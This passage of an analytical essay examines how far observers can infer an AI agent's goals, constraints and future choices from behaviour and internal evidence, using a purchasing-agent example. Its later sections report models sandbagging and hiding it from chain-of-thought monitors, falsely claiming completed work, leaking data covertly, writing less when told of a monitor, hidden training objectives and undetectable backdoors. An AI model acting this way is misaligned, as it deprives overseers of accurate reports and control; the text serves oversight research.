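The argument assumes a programming language in which these steps are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that, for people, a realistic pair is much more complex than the trivial ones, because a realistic planner must describe a person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture applies less to a simple purchasing program, whose true goal and planner may take only a few lines to describe. Even for such a program, simplicity cannot distinguish the goal from its opposite.

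People nevertheless infer each other's goals every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An auditor who assumes that a buyer is not trying to fail is sensibly relying on one of these shared assumptions.

A more precise assumption can mislead. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no simple model can fully capture how human preferences lead to behaviour. Suppose a buyer has no preference between suppliers A and B but picks the first quote on the list 80% of the time, and A's quote always comes first. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model with β = 0.01 will conclude that the buyer considers A better by £139. More orders will make that figure more precise, but reversing the list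 would show it is wrong.

### Constraints that do not bind

An observer who knows an agent's goal may want to find its constraints. A *binding constraint* changes what the agent does. If a constraint permits the best of all possible actions, an optimal agent takes that action with or without the constraint.

Suppose that, under present conditions, the purchasing agent's best order never costs more than £8,000. It will make the same choices whether its cap is £9,000, £10,000 or absent. If it places orders for £8,000, the observer can rule out that it is obeying a lower cap. Even unlimited observations under these conditions would not narrow the possibilities further, so the cap is only partially identified, and there may be no cap at all.

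A cap can have a small observable effect if the agent makes mistakes, because it prevents some of them. If an uncapped agent would sometimes exceed £10,000 by mistake, a long record with no order above that amount is some evidence of a cap. By the rule of three, the record must be very long if such mistakes are rare.

### Orders that separate two motives

The commission rule raises the same difficulty. Ignoring the supplier limit, suppose A pays a commission and is cheaper than B on 90 of the month's 100 orders. An honest agent buys from the cheaper supplier and a commission-seeking agent buys from A, but each chooses the other supplier 5% of the time. When A is cheaper, both agents choose A 95% of the time, so those 90 orders don't change the odds between the two motives. On the other 10 orders, the commission-seeking agent still chooses A 95% of the time, but the honest agent does so only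 5% of the time. Each of these orders that goes to A multiplies the odds of commission-seeking by 19, so two multiply them by 361.

A real agent may care about both prices and commissions. Suppose it values each pound of commission as much as w pounds of the company's money, and A pays a commission of £100. The agent then buys from B only if B is cheaper by more than 100w pounds. If it chooses A when B is £10 cheaper but chooses B when B is £20 cheaper, w is between 0.1 and 0.2.

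An honest agent has a w of zero. Choices cannot show that w is exactly zero, but an agent that chooses B to save £1 has a w of at most 0.01. An order on which B is £500 cheaper shows only whether w is above or below 5. To detect a slight bias, an auditor should therefore look at orders on which B is only slightly cheaper.

Even these orders may be misleading if A has some other advantage, such as faster delivery. The company could persuade A to withdraw the commission on a random half of orders. It would then tell the agent which orders those are and keep everything else the same. If the agent chooses A less often on those orders than on the rest, the commission affects its choices.

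### Not allowed or not wanted

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) presents a method for finding unstated constraints. It starts from a model of the environment and a reward assumed to be known, then looks for the constraints that best explain the agent's choices. In the paper's example, a general model of driving allows speeds of up to 500 km/h and accelerations of up to 12 m/s², but a particular driver never exceeds 100 km/h or 4 m/s². The speed limit may come from the law and the acceleration limit from the engine. The method treats both as constraints and does not distinguish legal limits from physical ones.

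Before any constraint is added, the model gives each possible trace a probability proportional to e^R, where R is its total reward. Suppose that a constraint excludes traces with a combined probability of m. The probability of every remaining trace then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − m), and the probability of N independent traces that all satisfy the constraint rises by

1/(1 − m)ᴺ.

The best constraint is therefore the one that excludes the most probable behaviour that the agent never showed. If the model predicts that 10% of orders will exceed £10,000, and none of 40 orders does, a cap at that amount makes the record about 68 times as probable. A single order for £12,000 would rule out the cap, even if the order was a mistake, because Scobee and Sastry require every trace to satisfy the constraint.

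Forbidding another action that the agent has never taken cannot make the record less probable. Taken to its limit, Scobee and Sastry's method would therefore forbid every action missing from the record. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a later paper that builds on the method, describes it as starting with no constraints and repeatedly adding the one that most improves the fit. The observer has to restrict the candidate constraints or decide when to stop adding them.

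The inference also depends heavily on knowing the agent's reward. Suppose the purchasing agent never buys from B. The company may have banned B, or the agent may dislike B. In the model, a dislike of strength c multiplies the probability of a trace with one order from B by e⁻ᶜ. For large c this factor is almost zero, so a strong dislike looks much like a ban. If B offers a discount of £1,000 and the agent accepts, the observer can reject the claim that the agent obeys a ban. If the agent refuses, it may be obeying a ban or have a dislike worth more than £1,000. Refusals of larger discounts can rule out stronger dislikes, but they can never verify the ban.

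Scobee and Sastry reduced this problem in an experiment with people walking around an obstacle. They first learned a reward from recordings of people crossing the empty space, then used later recordings to detect the obstacle. A company could similarly compare the agent's orders before and after introducing a rule. The comparison works only if the agent's preferences stayed the same.

Caution can also look like a constraint. If the agent pays in dollars and the exchange rate may change before payment, it may refuse orders above £9,500 to avoid breaking the £10,000 cap by accident. An observer could then mistake £9,500 for the cap. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to uncertain outcomes of this kind and accounts for the agent's tolerance of risk.

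### Changing the environment to reveal a limit

An agent may ignore a factor because it cannot take that factor into account or because doing so would bring no benefit. Metelli, Manneschi and Restelli (2019), in *Policy Space Identification in Configurable Environments*, describe a policy by a list of numbers, or parameters. The agent controls some of these, and the others stay at zero. For example, one parameter might be the weight the purchasing agent gives to delivery time, which would be zero if the agent could not see delivery times.

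Metelli and colleagues' test compares how well the data fit with the parameter free and with it set to zero. If setting it to zero makes the fit significantly worse, the agent probably controls the parameter. If the fit is about the same, either the agent does not control it or zero was the best choice. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid wants to reach the right-hand edge. Its vertical position is irrelevant, so its choices don't show whether it can see that position. If the goal moves to the upper right corner, an agent that can see its vertical position will start to use it.

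The company could do the same with delivery times. While the warehouse is full, the agent has no reason to pay for faster delivery. If the company lets stocks run low, an agent that can see delivery times should begin to prefer the faster supplier. If the agent still ignores them, it is more likely that it can't see them, but it may also be slow to adapt or not care whether stocks run out. Metelli and colleagues avoid these explanations by assuming that the agent is optimal in each environment. They choose the new environment that makes the test most likely to detect a parameter the agent controls.

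Testing one parameter at a time can fail if two parameters can substitute for each other. If the agent sees each price in both pounds and pence, it needs only one of them, so neither will appear necessary when tested alone. Testing every combination avoids this mistake, but 20 parameters have more than a million combinations. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (Cipresso, 2026) proposes a similar use of changing environments in psychology, using virtual reality to vary what people experience while controlling the conditions.

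### An experiment with role-playing models

In most real cases nobody knows an agent's motives well enough to check an inference about them. Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, avoided this problem by assigning the motives. They instructed Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, to play characters exploring a grid. There were 36 character profiles, each combining one of four motives (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine belief systems from the game Dungeons & Dragons. Each belief system pairs good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic.

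In the final version, 81% of the squares contained an encounter designed to test the character's values, such as an offer of power from a corrupt official. After filtering, Starace and Soule had 10,338 runs with about 1.2 million recorded steps. They trained neural networks on 70% of the runs, used 15% to choose between versions of the networks, and tested the chosen ones on the rest.

| What the networks inferred | Accuracy | Accuracy by chance | Information recovered |
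|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | 98–100% | 25% | 1.95 of 2.00 bits |
| Belief system | 34.0% | 11.1% | 0.52 of 3.17 bits |

The result for motives depends on which motives were tested. A character that wants speed takes few steps, and one that wants wealth collects valuable objects, so the four motives lead to different actions almost by definition. The experiment did not include motives that usually lead to the same choice, as honesty and commission-seeking do when A is cheaper. The networks also read the characters' questions, some of which nearly revealed the motive, though accuracy was just as high in earlier versions of the experiment.

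Belief systems were harder to infer because different beliefs can lead to the same action. A character may help a stranger out of compassion, to follow a rule or in the hope of a favour. Accuracy averaged 34.0%, and ranged from 23.2% for "lawful neutral" characters to 59.4% for "chaotic evil" ones. A better network might infer more from the same behaviour, since an older type had reached only 24%. But if Llama plays two belief systems in the same way, no network can tell them apart.

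Llama did not always act in character. Starace and Soule kept only runs that scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for consistency with the assigned profile, which should make inference easier than it would be with less consistent agents. But in one of their examples, a "chaotic evil" character reported a cruel prison warden to the authorities, and the action still scored 0.9. Starace and Soule say such behaviour is widespread in their data and probably results from Llama's safety training. The label "evil" is therefore a more reliable description of Llama's instructions than of its behaviour.

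When Starace and Soule applied the same networks to characters played by three other language models, accuracy on motives fell to between 59% and 64%. Accuracy on belief systems fell to 16.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, 21.5% for Mistral-7B and 11.4% for Llama 3.3-70B. Starace and Soule describe all three belief-system results as chance-level, although 21.5% is nearly twice chance. The networks classified 99% of Llama's runs as "lawful good". An independent judge found that Llama played its roles as coherently as the other models, but its questions averaged 40 words, compared with 14 for the original model. The networks had apparently learned how motives and beliefs appear in the original model's style of play.

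Role-playing models are useful for testing a method of inference because the researcher knows which profile each agent received. If a method fails even on these agents, we have reason to doubt that it will work on people. Success is weaker evidence, since accuracy fell sharply even from one language model to another. A role-playing model also acts out its assigned motive openly, whereas a buyer who takes commissions has a reason to make each order look honest.

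## Predicting choices in situations never observed

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict its choices in a new situation, because those choices also depend on what the agent expects its actions to achieve there. Suppose the purchasing agent wants goods to arrive undamaged, and the company, which has shipped some orders by air and others by sea, announces that all orders will now travel by air. The agent's next choice of supplier depends partly on how well it expects goods that have always gone by sea to survive a flight.

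Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far an agent's past behaviour narrows down what it will choose in situations never observed. The choice is only partially identified, since past behaviour may rule out some options without singling out one.

### Causal models and interventions

A *structural causal model* consists of a set of variables, a rule that computes each variable's value from other variables and hidden factors, and the probabilities of the hidden factors. In a model of the company's orders, the shipping method might depend on the goods' fragility, and damage might depend on the supplier, the shipping method and fragility.

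An *intervention* replaces the rule for a variable with a fixed value and leaves the other rules alone. Its results can differ from those of past cases that had the same value. For example, if staff have sent only sturdy goods by air, few air orders will have arrived damaged. Sending everything by air would put fragile goods on planes too, so a larger share of air orders could arrive damaged.

Bellot and colleagues make three assumptions:

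1. The agent behaves as if it used some structural causal model, its *world model*. This is a claim about its behaviour, and its inner workings may look quite different. The agent's beliefs are the probabilities that the model implies.
2. The agent is *grounded*, which means that its world model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer watched it.
3. The agent chooses whatever gives the highest expected utility under its world model. Utility lies between 0 and 1, and the observer can see it in the record.

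The observer also needs results for every decision. If the agent has never bought from B, the record contains no information about B's goods.

### Two models that fit the same record

In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure is either 0 or 1, and utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. A hidden factor divides patients into five equally likely types. The table shows which treatments work for each type in the record, and which would work under two possible world models if a second drug fixed everyone's blood pressure at 1.

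| Type | Usual blood pressure | What works in the record | What works at pressure 1, first model | What works at pressure 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |

The observer sees blood pressure, treatment and outcome, but not the patient's type. Both models imply the same probabilities for these three variables. In both, treatment 1 works for 3/5 of patients and treatment 0 for 2/5, so an agent that must give every patient the same treatment prefers treatment 1.

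Once the second drug fixes blood pressure at 1, the two models lead to different choices. Under the first model, treatment 1 works for 4/5 of patients and treatment 0 for 1/5, so the agent chooses treatment 1. Under the second model, treatment 1 works for 2/5 and treatment 0 for 4/5, so it chooses treatment 0. Even with an unlimited record, the observer cannot tell which model the agent has, and so cannot predict its choice.

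The models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1, but different predictions for the other three types, because the record has no data on those patients at that pressure.

### When the observer can rule out a choice

The observer can still calculate the best and worst success rates the agent might expect from each treatment. Patients whose blood pressure was already 1 make up 2/5 of the total, and the second drug changes nothing for them. They all recover with treatment 1, so its success rate is between 2/5, if nobody else recovers, and 1, if everyone else does. Treatment 0 works for half of that same group, so its success rate is between 1/5 and 4/5. These ranges overlap, so the agent might prefer either treatment.

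Theorem 1 extends this comparison to agents that see some information, the *context* c, before they choose. Let z be the value that the intervention fixes. The observer can rule out decision e if and only if some other decision d satisfies

U(d) P_d(c, z) / [P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z)] > [U(e) P_e(c, z) + 1 − P_e(z)] / [P_e(c, z) + 1 − P_e(z)].

P_d(z) is the probability that a case in the original environment has the value z when the agent takes decision d. P_d(c, z) is the probability that it has both z and the context c, and U(d) is the average utility of such cases. The terms for e are defined the same way.

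The left side is the lowest expected utility the agent could assign to d after the intervention, and the right side is the highest it could assign to e. The term 1 − P_d(z) is the share of cases that the intervention changes. We get the lowest value for d by assuming that all of these cases end up in context c with a utility of 0, and the highest value for e by assuming that they all end up there with a utility of 1.

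If no alternative d satisfies the inequality, at least one world model that fits the record makes e the better choice for each alternative. Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* if the observer can exclude at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can exclude all but one. When there are only two decisions, an observer who can exclude one can predict the other.

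### Why familiar values help

Suppose the agent sees nothing relevant before it chooses, and its decision does not affect z. If a share q of past cases had the value z, the condition becomes

U(d) − U(e) > (1 − q)/q.

The right side falls as q rises, because the intervention then changes fewer cases and fewer results are unknown. Suppose 90% of the company's past orders went by air, and 95% of A's air orders and 70% of B's arrived undamaged. When everything goes by air, the agent must expect at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of A's orders to arrive undamaged. For B, it can expect at most 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 = 73%, so the observer can rule out B.

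If only 60% of past orders had gone by air, the limits would be 57% for A and 82% for B, and the agent might choose either. With these damage rates, we can predict the choice only if q, the share of past orders sent by air, exceeds 80%. In the medical example, the corresponding share would have to exceed two thirds, but it is only 40%.

Since utilities differ by at most 1, q must always be above one half. The intervention may be new, but the value it fixes must have occurred in the observed runs. If no order had ever gone by air, q would be zero and the observer could exclude nothing. For the same reason, if an auditor was reading the log during every observed run, the observer cannot exclude any behaviour once the auditor leaves, even for an agent that satisfies all three assumptions.

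A rare context also makes prediction harder. Suppose the agent is choosing a supplier for glass, and only 5% of past orders were glass orders sent by air. With the other figures unchanged, A's lower limit is 32% and B's upper limit is 90%. The limits are this loose because the theorem allows for the possibility that every former sea order becomes an order for glass. If the observer can assume the agent knows that shipping doesn't change what the company orders, the observer can look at glass orders alone, and can rule out B again if 90% of those went by air.

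The condition uses the results of each decision but not how often the agent chose it. The company could get the same bounds from a trial of the two suppliers that didn't involve the agent. Facts about the suppliers limit the agent's beliefs only because of the assumption of grounding.

### Other kinds of change

Records from several environments can narrow the range of possible beliefs. Suppose all orders will now go by air in a new kind of packaging, a combination only 30% of ordinary orders had. If the company once ran a trial in which every order had the new packaging, and 90% of those went by air, the observer can use the trial instead of the ordinary records. Bellot and colleagues state an exact condition for any number of environments, but prove it exact for only two.

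If the agent learns that shipping arrangements will change but not how, the observer cannot rule out any choice. The agent might expect every order to travel by the method it would not have used before, and the record contains no results for orders shipped that way.

Knowing how common each context will be after the change helps somewhat. In the paper's example, a hospital deploys the medical AI among older patients, 90% of whom have a blood pressure of 1. For these patients, treatment 1 must work at least 33% of the time and treatment 0 at most 89%, so treatment 0 could be better by up to 56 percentage points. The paper's formula allows treatment 1 to be better by up to 100 points, but only by giving it an impossible success rate of 111%. Capping that rate at 100% reduces the limit to 89 points. The calculation assumes that the older patients differ from the younger ones only in what determines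 their blood pressure, which is unlikely in practice.

### When the assumptions hold only approximately

An agent's beliefs may be slightly wrong even in a familiar environment. Bellot and colleagues allow the agent's probability for any event to differ from the true one by up to 0.1. In the original example, treatment 0 could be better by at most 40 points and treatment 1 by at most 80. Allowing for error, they estimate these limits at 55 and 88 points by drawing random sets of beliefs and taking the worst case found. Random draws can miss the true worst case. A direct calculation gives 60 and 90 points, and an observer who needs a guarantee should use these larger figures.

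An agent may also overlook small differences between options. In the shipping example, A's lower limit exceeds B's upper limit by 12.5 points. An agent that overlooks differences of up to 10 points will still choose A, but one that overlooks differences of 20 points might choose B.

More seriously, the agent may be pursuing something other than the utility in the record. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical AI with its own measure of health, which counts at least 90% of real recoveries as successes. By that measure, treatment 0 could be better by up to 64 points, or treatment 1 by up to 82. The 90% condition does not limit how the agent counts patients who do not recover. The agent might count all of them as successes under one treatment, so no record could exclude either treatment, even if it counted all real recoveries correctly. To exclude a choice, the observer would also need to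 know a limit on how often the agent counts failures as successes.

Knowing more about causes can tighten the bounds. If the agent knows that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, it will expect patients whose pressure the drug fixes at 1 to respond like those who already had that pressure. Treatment 1 worked for all of those patients and treatment 0 for half, so the observer can predict that the agent will choose treatment 1. This condition doesn't hold in either model in the table, because the patient's type affects both blood pressure and recovery.

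### Beliefs about harm and fairness

The same method can put bounds on an agent's beliefs about the harm it causes. By one common definition, a treatment harms a patient who does not recover with it but would have recovered with the default treatment. Nobody sees the same patient receive both treatments, so the observer has to infer the amount of harm from the overall success rates.

The bound in the paper appears to contain an error. If both treatments always work, neither can harm anyone, but the printed formula gives a minimum harm of 100%. Bellot and colleagues attribute their result to Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*. As *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) presents that earlier result, the relevant terms imply

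max(0, s₀ − s) ≤ harm ≤ min(s₀, 1 − s),

where s is the success rate of the chosen treatment and s₀ that of the default. In the medical example, choosing treatment 0 when treatment 1 is the default gives s = 0.4 and s₀ = 0.6. A grounded agent must therefore believe that this choice harms between 20% and 60% of patients. The observer can be sure that the agent expects some harm.

Fairness is harder to infer. Under one definition, a decision is fair if a patient's expected outcome would be the same had the patient belonged to a different group. Suppose 70% of women recover with a certain treatment. The agent might believe that anywhere from 0% to 100% of the women given this treatment would have recovered if they had been men. The difference from the actual rate could be anywhere from −70 to +30 percentage points, and such a range always includes zero. The record can therefore never show that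 the agent believes its decision is unfair, or close to fair, in this sense.

The paper presents a second definition, based on the direct effect of group membership with everything else held fixed, as one that behaviour does constrain. But the range of values that behaviour allows under this definition also always includes zero and is at least 100 points wide. Both definitions concern the agent's beliefs about outcomes. Whether its choices depend on a patient's sex is a separate question, which a tester can study by changing only the sex in the agent's input.

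### How close real agents come

Without assumptions about the agent, its past behaviour implies nothing about what it will do in a new situation. The purchasing agent could have bought from A every month so far and still switch to B as soon as the company announces that everything will go by air. The three assumptions exclude that policy in the example where 90% of past orders went by air, so the prediction is only as reliable as those assumptions.

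The first assumption has some support. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) proved in *General agents need world models* that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Bellot and colleagues also cite experiments on language models. In one, a model trained on descriptions of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board and used it to predict legal moves in positions it had not seen.

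Neither result establishes grounding, which requires correct beliefs about the effects of every available decision. Bellot and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume grounding for an agent trained in the same environment by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives rewards. A language model trained mostly on text about purchasing has had less chance to learn the effects of its own orders. The observer must also know what the model is trying to maximise, and a record of rewards from training is not enough to determine this.

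Language models do not always choose consistently either. Santos-Grueiro's small model gave different answers when only the wording of an announcement changed. An observer could treat each wording as a separate context, but most wordings would then be too rare for the theorem to rule anything out.

Some agents follow rules that override expected utility. If A's price for air delivery is £11,000, a purchasing agent that always obeys the £10,000 cap will buy from B, even if the theorem has ruled B out. Feedback can also cause prediction errors, because structural causal models usually exclude loops. A large buyer's orders may raise a supplier's prices, which then affect the buyer's next orders.

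The bounds also treat the shares in the record as exact. With only 50 past orders from each supplier, the 12.5-point margin in favour of A would have a standard error of about 8 points, which is too large for a confident prediction.

Bellot and colleagues did not test their bounds on trained agents, but a company could do so before relying on the bounds. It could run a copy of its purchasing agent on simulated orders that all go by air. If the copy repeatedly chose B when a large record had ruled out B, at least one assumption would be false. If it chose A, that would support the assumptions only weakly, because an agent that always buys from A would do the same. Asking a language model what it would do is quicker, but its answer may not match what it later does.

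## What evidence from inside the agent adds

An observer may be able to look inside an agent as well as watch it. A company whose purchasing agent is a program can read the code, any reasoning the agent writes down before an order, and the numbers the program computes along the way. This evidence can distinguish agents that act alike. If the program contains a line that checks for an auditor's login, reading that line reveals a fault that years of audits would not. But the same-signal criterion still applies, since two agents may match in everything the observer examines, inside and out, and differ in something else.

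### Reading the code

Reading the code solves the combination lock at once if the secret digits appear in the program. It also shows whether a machine looks up its answers, as Block's does, though not whether Block or Dennett is right about what that implies. But Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no single checker can correctly decide, for every agent's code, whether the agent obeys its rules.

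No checker can read any purchasing agent's code and always determine correctly whether the agent will ever break the £10,000 cap. For any program P that places no orders, we can write an agent that runs P and, if P finishes, orders a £12,000 machine. This agent breaks the cap exactly when P finishes, so such a checker could determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Rice showed that the same obstacle applies to every property of what programs compute, unless all programs have the property or none do.

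The theorem rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program. A checker that may answer "don't know" is possible, and an engineer can prove things about a particular program. For example, an engineer who confirms that a program can place orders only through a line that rejects amounts above £10,000 has verified the cap for all inputs, which no test could do. The proof covers only the program the engineer read, so the company must also check that this is the program placing its orders.

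Limiting a program's memory also removes the impossibility. A program with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so a checker can follow it until it finishes or returns to an earlier state, after which it will repeat forever. But 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so this check is often possible only in principle.

Language models are hard to verify because of their size. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out verification, because a model always finishes computing its next word. The code that runs the model is fairly short, and most of what determines its behaviour is in billions of numerical weights set by training. Even complete access to the weights may not be enough. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under a cryptographic assumption, that for one learning method someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient procedure can detect, even given the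 whole network and its training data.

### Reading the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they act. This text could help an auditor detect the commission rule when the supplier that pays a commission is also the cheaper one. If the agent writes that it is choosing A for the commission, the auditor has evidence that the orders alone don't provide. But the text doesn't capture all of the model's computation, so the absence of any mention of commissions is only weak evidence that the agent isn't following the rule.

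*Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines *monitorability* as how accurately a monitor, in this case another language model, can predict a specified property of an agent's behaviour. This definition does not require the chain of thought to be a faithful account of the agent's reasoning. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent. If an agent reasons openly in French, a monitor that cannot read French will learn nothing from that reasoning. In the paper's experiments, a monitor received the chain of thought alone, the actions and final answer alone, or all of these.

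To score a monitor, a researcher must know the right answer. Guan and colleagues obtained it in three ways:

- In *intervention* tests, they changed the agent's input, for example by adding a hint, and asked the monitor whether the change had influenced the agent's answer.
- In *process* tests, they used mathematics and physics problems with only a few known solutions. An agent that reached the correct answer had almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor had to find evidence of it.
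- In *outcome-property* tests, the result showed what the agent had done. If a coding task is impossible and the agent's program still passes every check, the agent must have cheated.

The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that guesses at random with even odds scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that is right on 99% of each kind scores 0.98.

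In intervention tests, the right answer is itself only partially identified. Suppose an agent answers a question with four options. Without a hint it guesses, so it picks option D 25% of the time. With a hint that recommends D, it follows the hint in 80% of runs and guesses in the rest, so it picks D in

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 85%

of runs. Guan and colleagues can measure only the 25% and the 85%. The hint raised the share by 60 points, so it was responsible for at least 0.60/0.85, or about 71%, of the D answers. In fact, the agent followed the hint in 0.80/0.85, or about 94%, of them. The difference comes from runs in which the agent followed the hint to an answer it would have guessed anyway. Since nobody can label the individual runs, a monitor gets full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least 71% of the D answers.

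Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions, and those that saw everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Monitors sometimes failed when the agent lacked a tool or piece of information it needed for a task and falsely claimed to have done the work. Such a lie requires little reasoning, so the chain of thought may contain no trace of it.

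Guan and colleagues also rewarded a model for reasoning that gave no clue about its later actions. The model learned to write much less, then began producing filler such as the single word "Weasel", and its monitorability fell sharply. When they penalised only the mention of three topics, including cheating, monitorability fell in just one of 13 evaluations. Two large runs of ordinary reinforcement learning did not reduce it overall. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have made OpenAI's agents seem easier to monitor than those of other companies.

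### A model that writes less down

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from an updated version of the 2025 tests. Monitors that read the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, and so did monitors that saw everything. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol.

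Most of the decline occurred because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, and sometimes none. The gap narrowed when it reasoned at length, but not in every test. For example, when a patient's own opinion influenced Astra's diagnosis, its reasoning often gave what looked like an independent justification. A buyer who chooses A for the commission could likewise write that A delivers faster. The better result for actions also doesn't show that Astra is more open. In one test, both models secretly leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them less skilfully.

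OpenAI also tested how well the models could control their reasoning by asking them to follow arbitrary rules in it, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. In another test, OpenAI told the models to deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that read their reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Observing an agent's actions cannot make up for what the monitor misses, because an agent that fails on purpose may give the same answers as one that can do no better.

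A monitor's presence can also act as a regime cue. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When OpenAI also told Astra about the monitor, Astra wrote less and the monitor missed many more attacks, although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught them all.

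Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task in innocent-looking text, so evasion may be limited to tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning. But Astra can do more of these tasks than Sol could. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra solves half of the mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol solves half of those that take 3.6 minutes, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

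OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol despite this decline. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the rate of correct flags is the violation rate multiplied by the share of violations that the monitor catches. If the monitor caught half as large a share of Astra's violations, correct flags would halve even if Astra behaved no better.

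Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly so that a model can do more computation before it writes each word. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were more concerned about other developers, who they feared would extend the technique until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that design changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought.

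### Reading internal states

OpenAI names monitoring of internal activity as one alternative to reading the chain of thought. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* turns these into a score. If the activations are h₁, …, hₙ, the score is

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b,

and the probe raises a flag when the score is above zero. To build one, a researcher collects examples with known labels, such as honest and deceptive answers, and finds the weights w₁, …, wₙ and the constant b that best separate them.

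*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), a position paper from Lexsi Labs, describes results from a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. That study's probes separated honest answers from strategically deceptive ones with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. They caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Most flags could still be false in ordinary use. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of deceptive answers will flag 95 deceptive answers and 999 honest ones in every 100,000.

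Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective, which three of the teams identified. Seth and Sankarapu cite this result as support for tools that examine a model's internal workings. However, the team that failed lacked access to the training data as well as those tools, so the comparison does not show how much the tools contributed.

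Three successes are also a small sample. Even if a team with full access had only a 37% chance of finding such an objective, three out of three would succeed 5% of the time. An audit that finds nothing is therefore limited evidence that a model has no hidden objective. All three teams investigated the same model, so their success is little evidence that teams could find other kinds of objectives.

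A probe is only as trustworthy as its labels, which usually come from behaviour or from instructions to the model. Suppose the company wants a probe for commission-seeking. It can use orders where A is slightly more expensive, labelling a purchase from A as commission-seeking and a purchase from B as honest. The company would most like to use the probe on orders where A is cheaper, because both motives then lead to the same choice. But it has no labels for those orders, so it cannot check the probe's accuracy there and has to assume that each motive produces similar activations in both situations. Srivastava's formula for the number of inputs a probe needs does not solve this problem, because it takes the probe's accuracy as given.

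A probe may also detect information that the agent does not use, or miss information that it does, as the classifier did in Santos-Grueiro's experiment with regime-blind training. Researchers can test whether the agent uses certain information by *activation patching*, which means replacing some of its activations with those from a different input and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Suppose A costs £10 more than B and pays a commission, and the agent chooses A. If the company substitutes activations from a run without the commission and the agent switches to B, the commission probably affected the choice. If A is cheaper, the agent may choose A either way, so the test may not reveal its motive.

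### Several explanations for one network

Full access to a network may not be enough to identify a single explanation of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logic problems such as XOR, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". A full explanation must specify both the steps and the parts of the network that carry them out.

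Méloux and colleagues studied a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 *circuits*, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly without the rest. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates that matched their activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for them in the same network. They tested each possible match by changing a step in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, then checking whether both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

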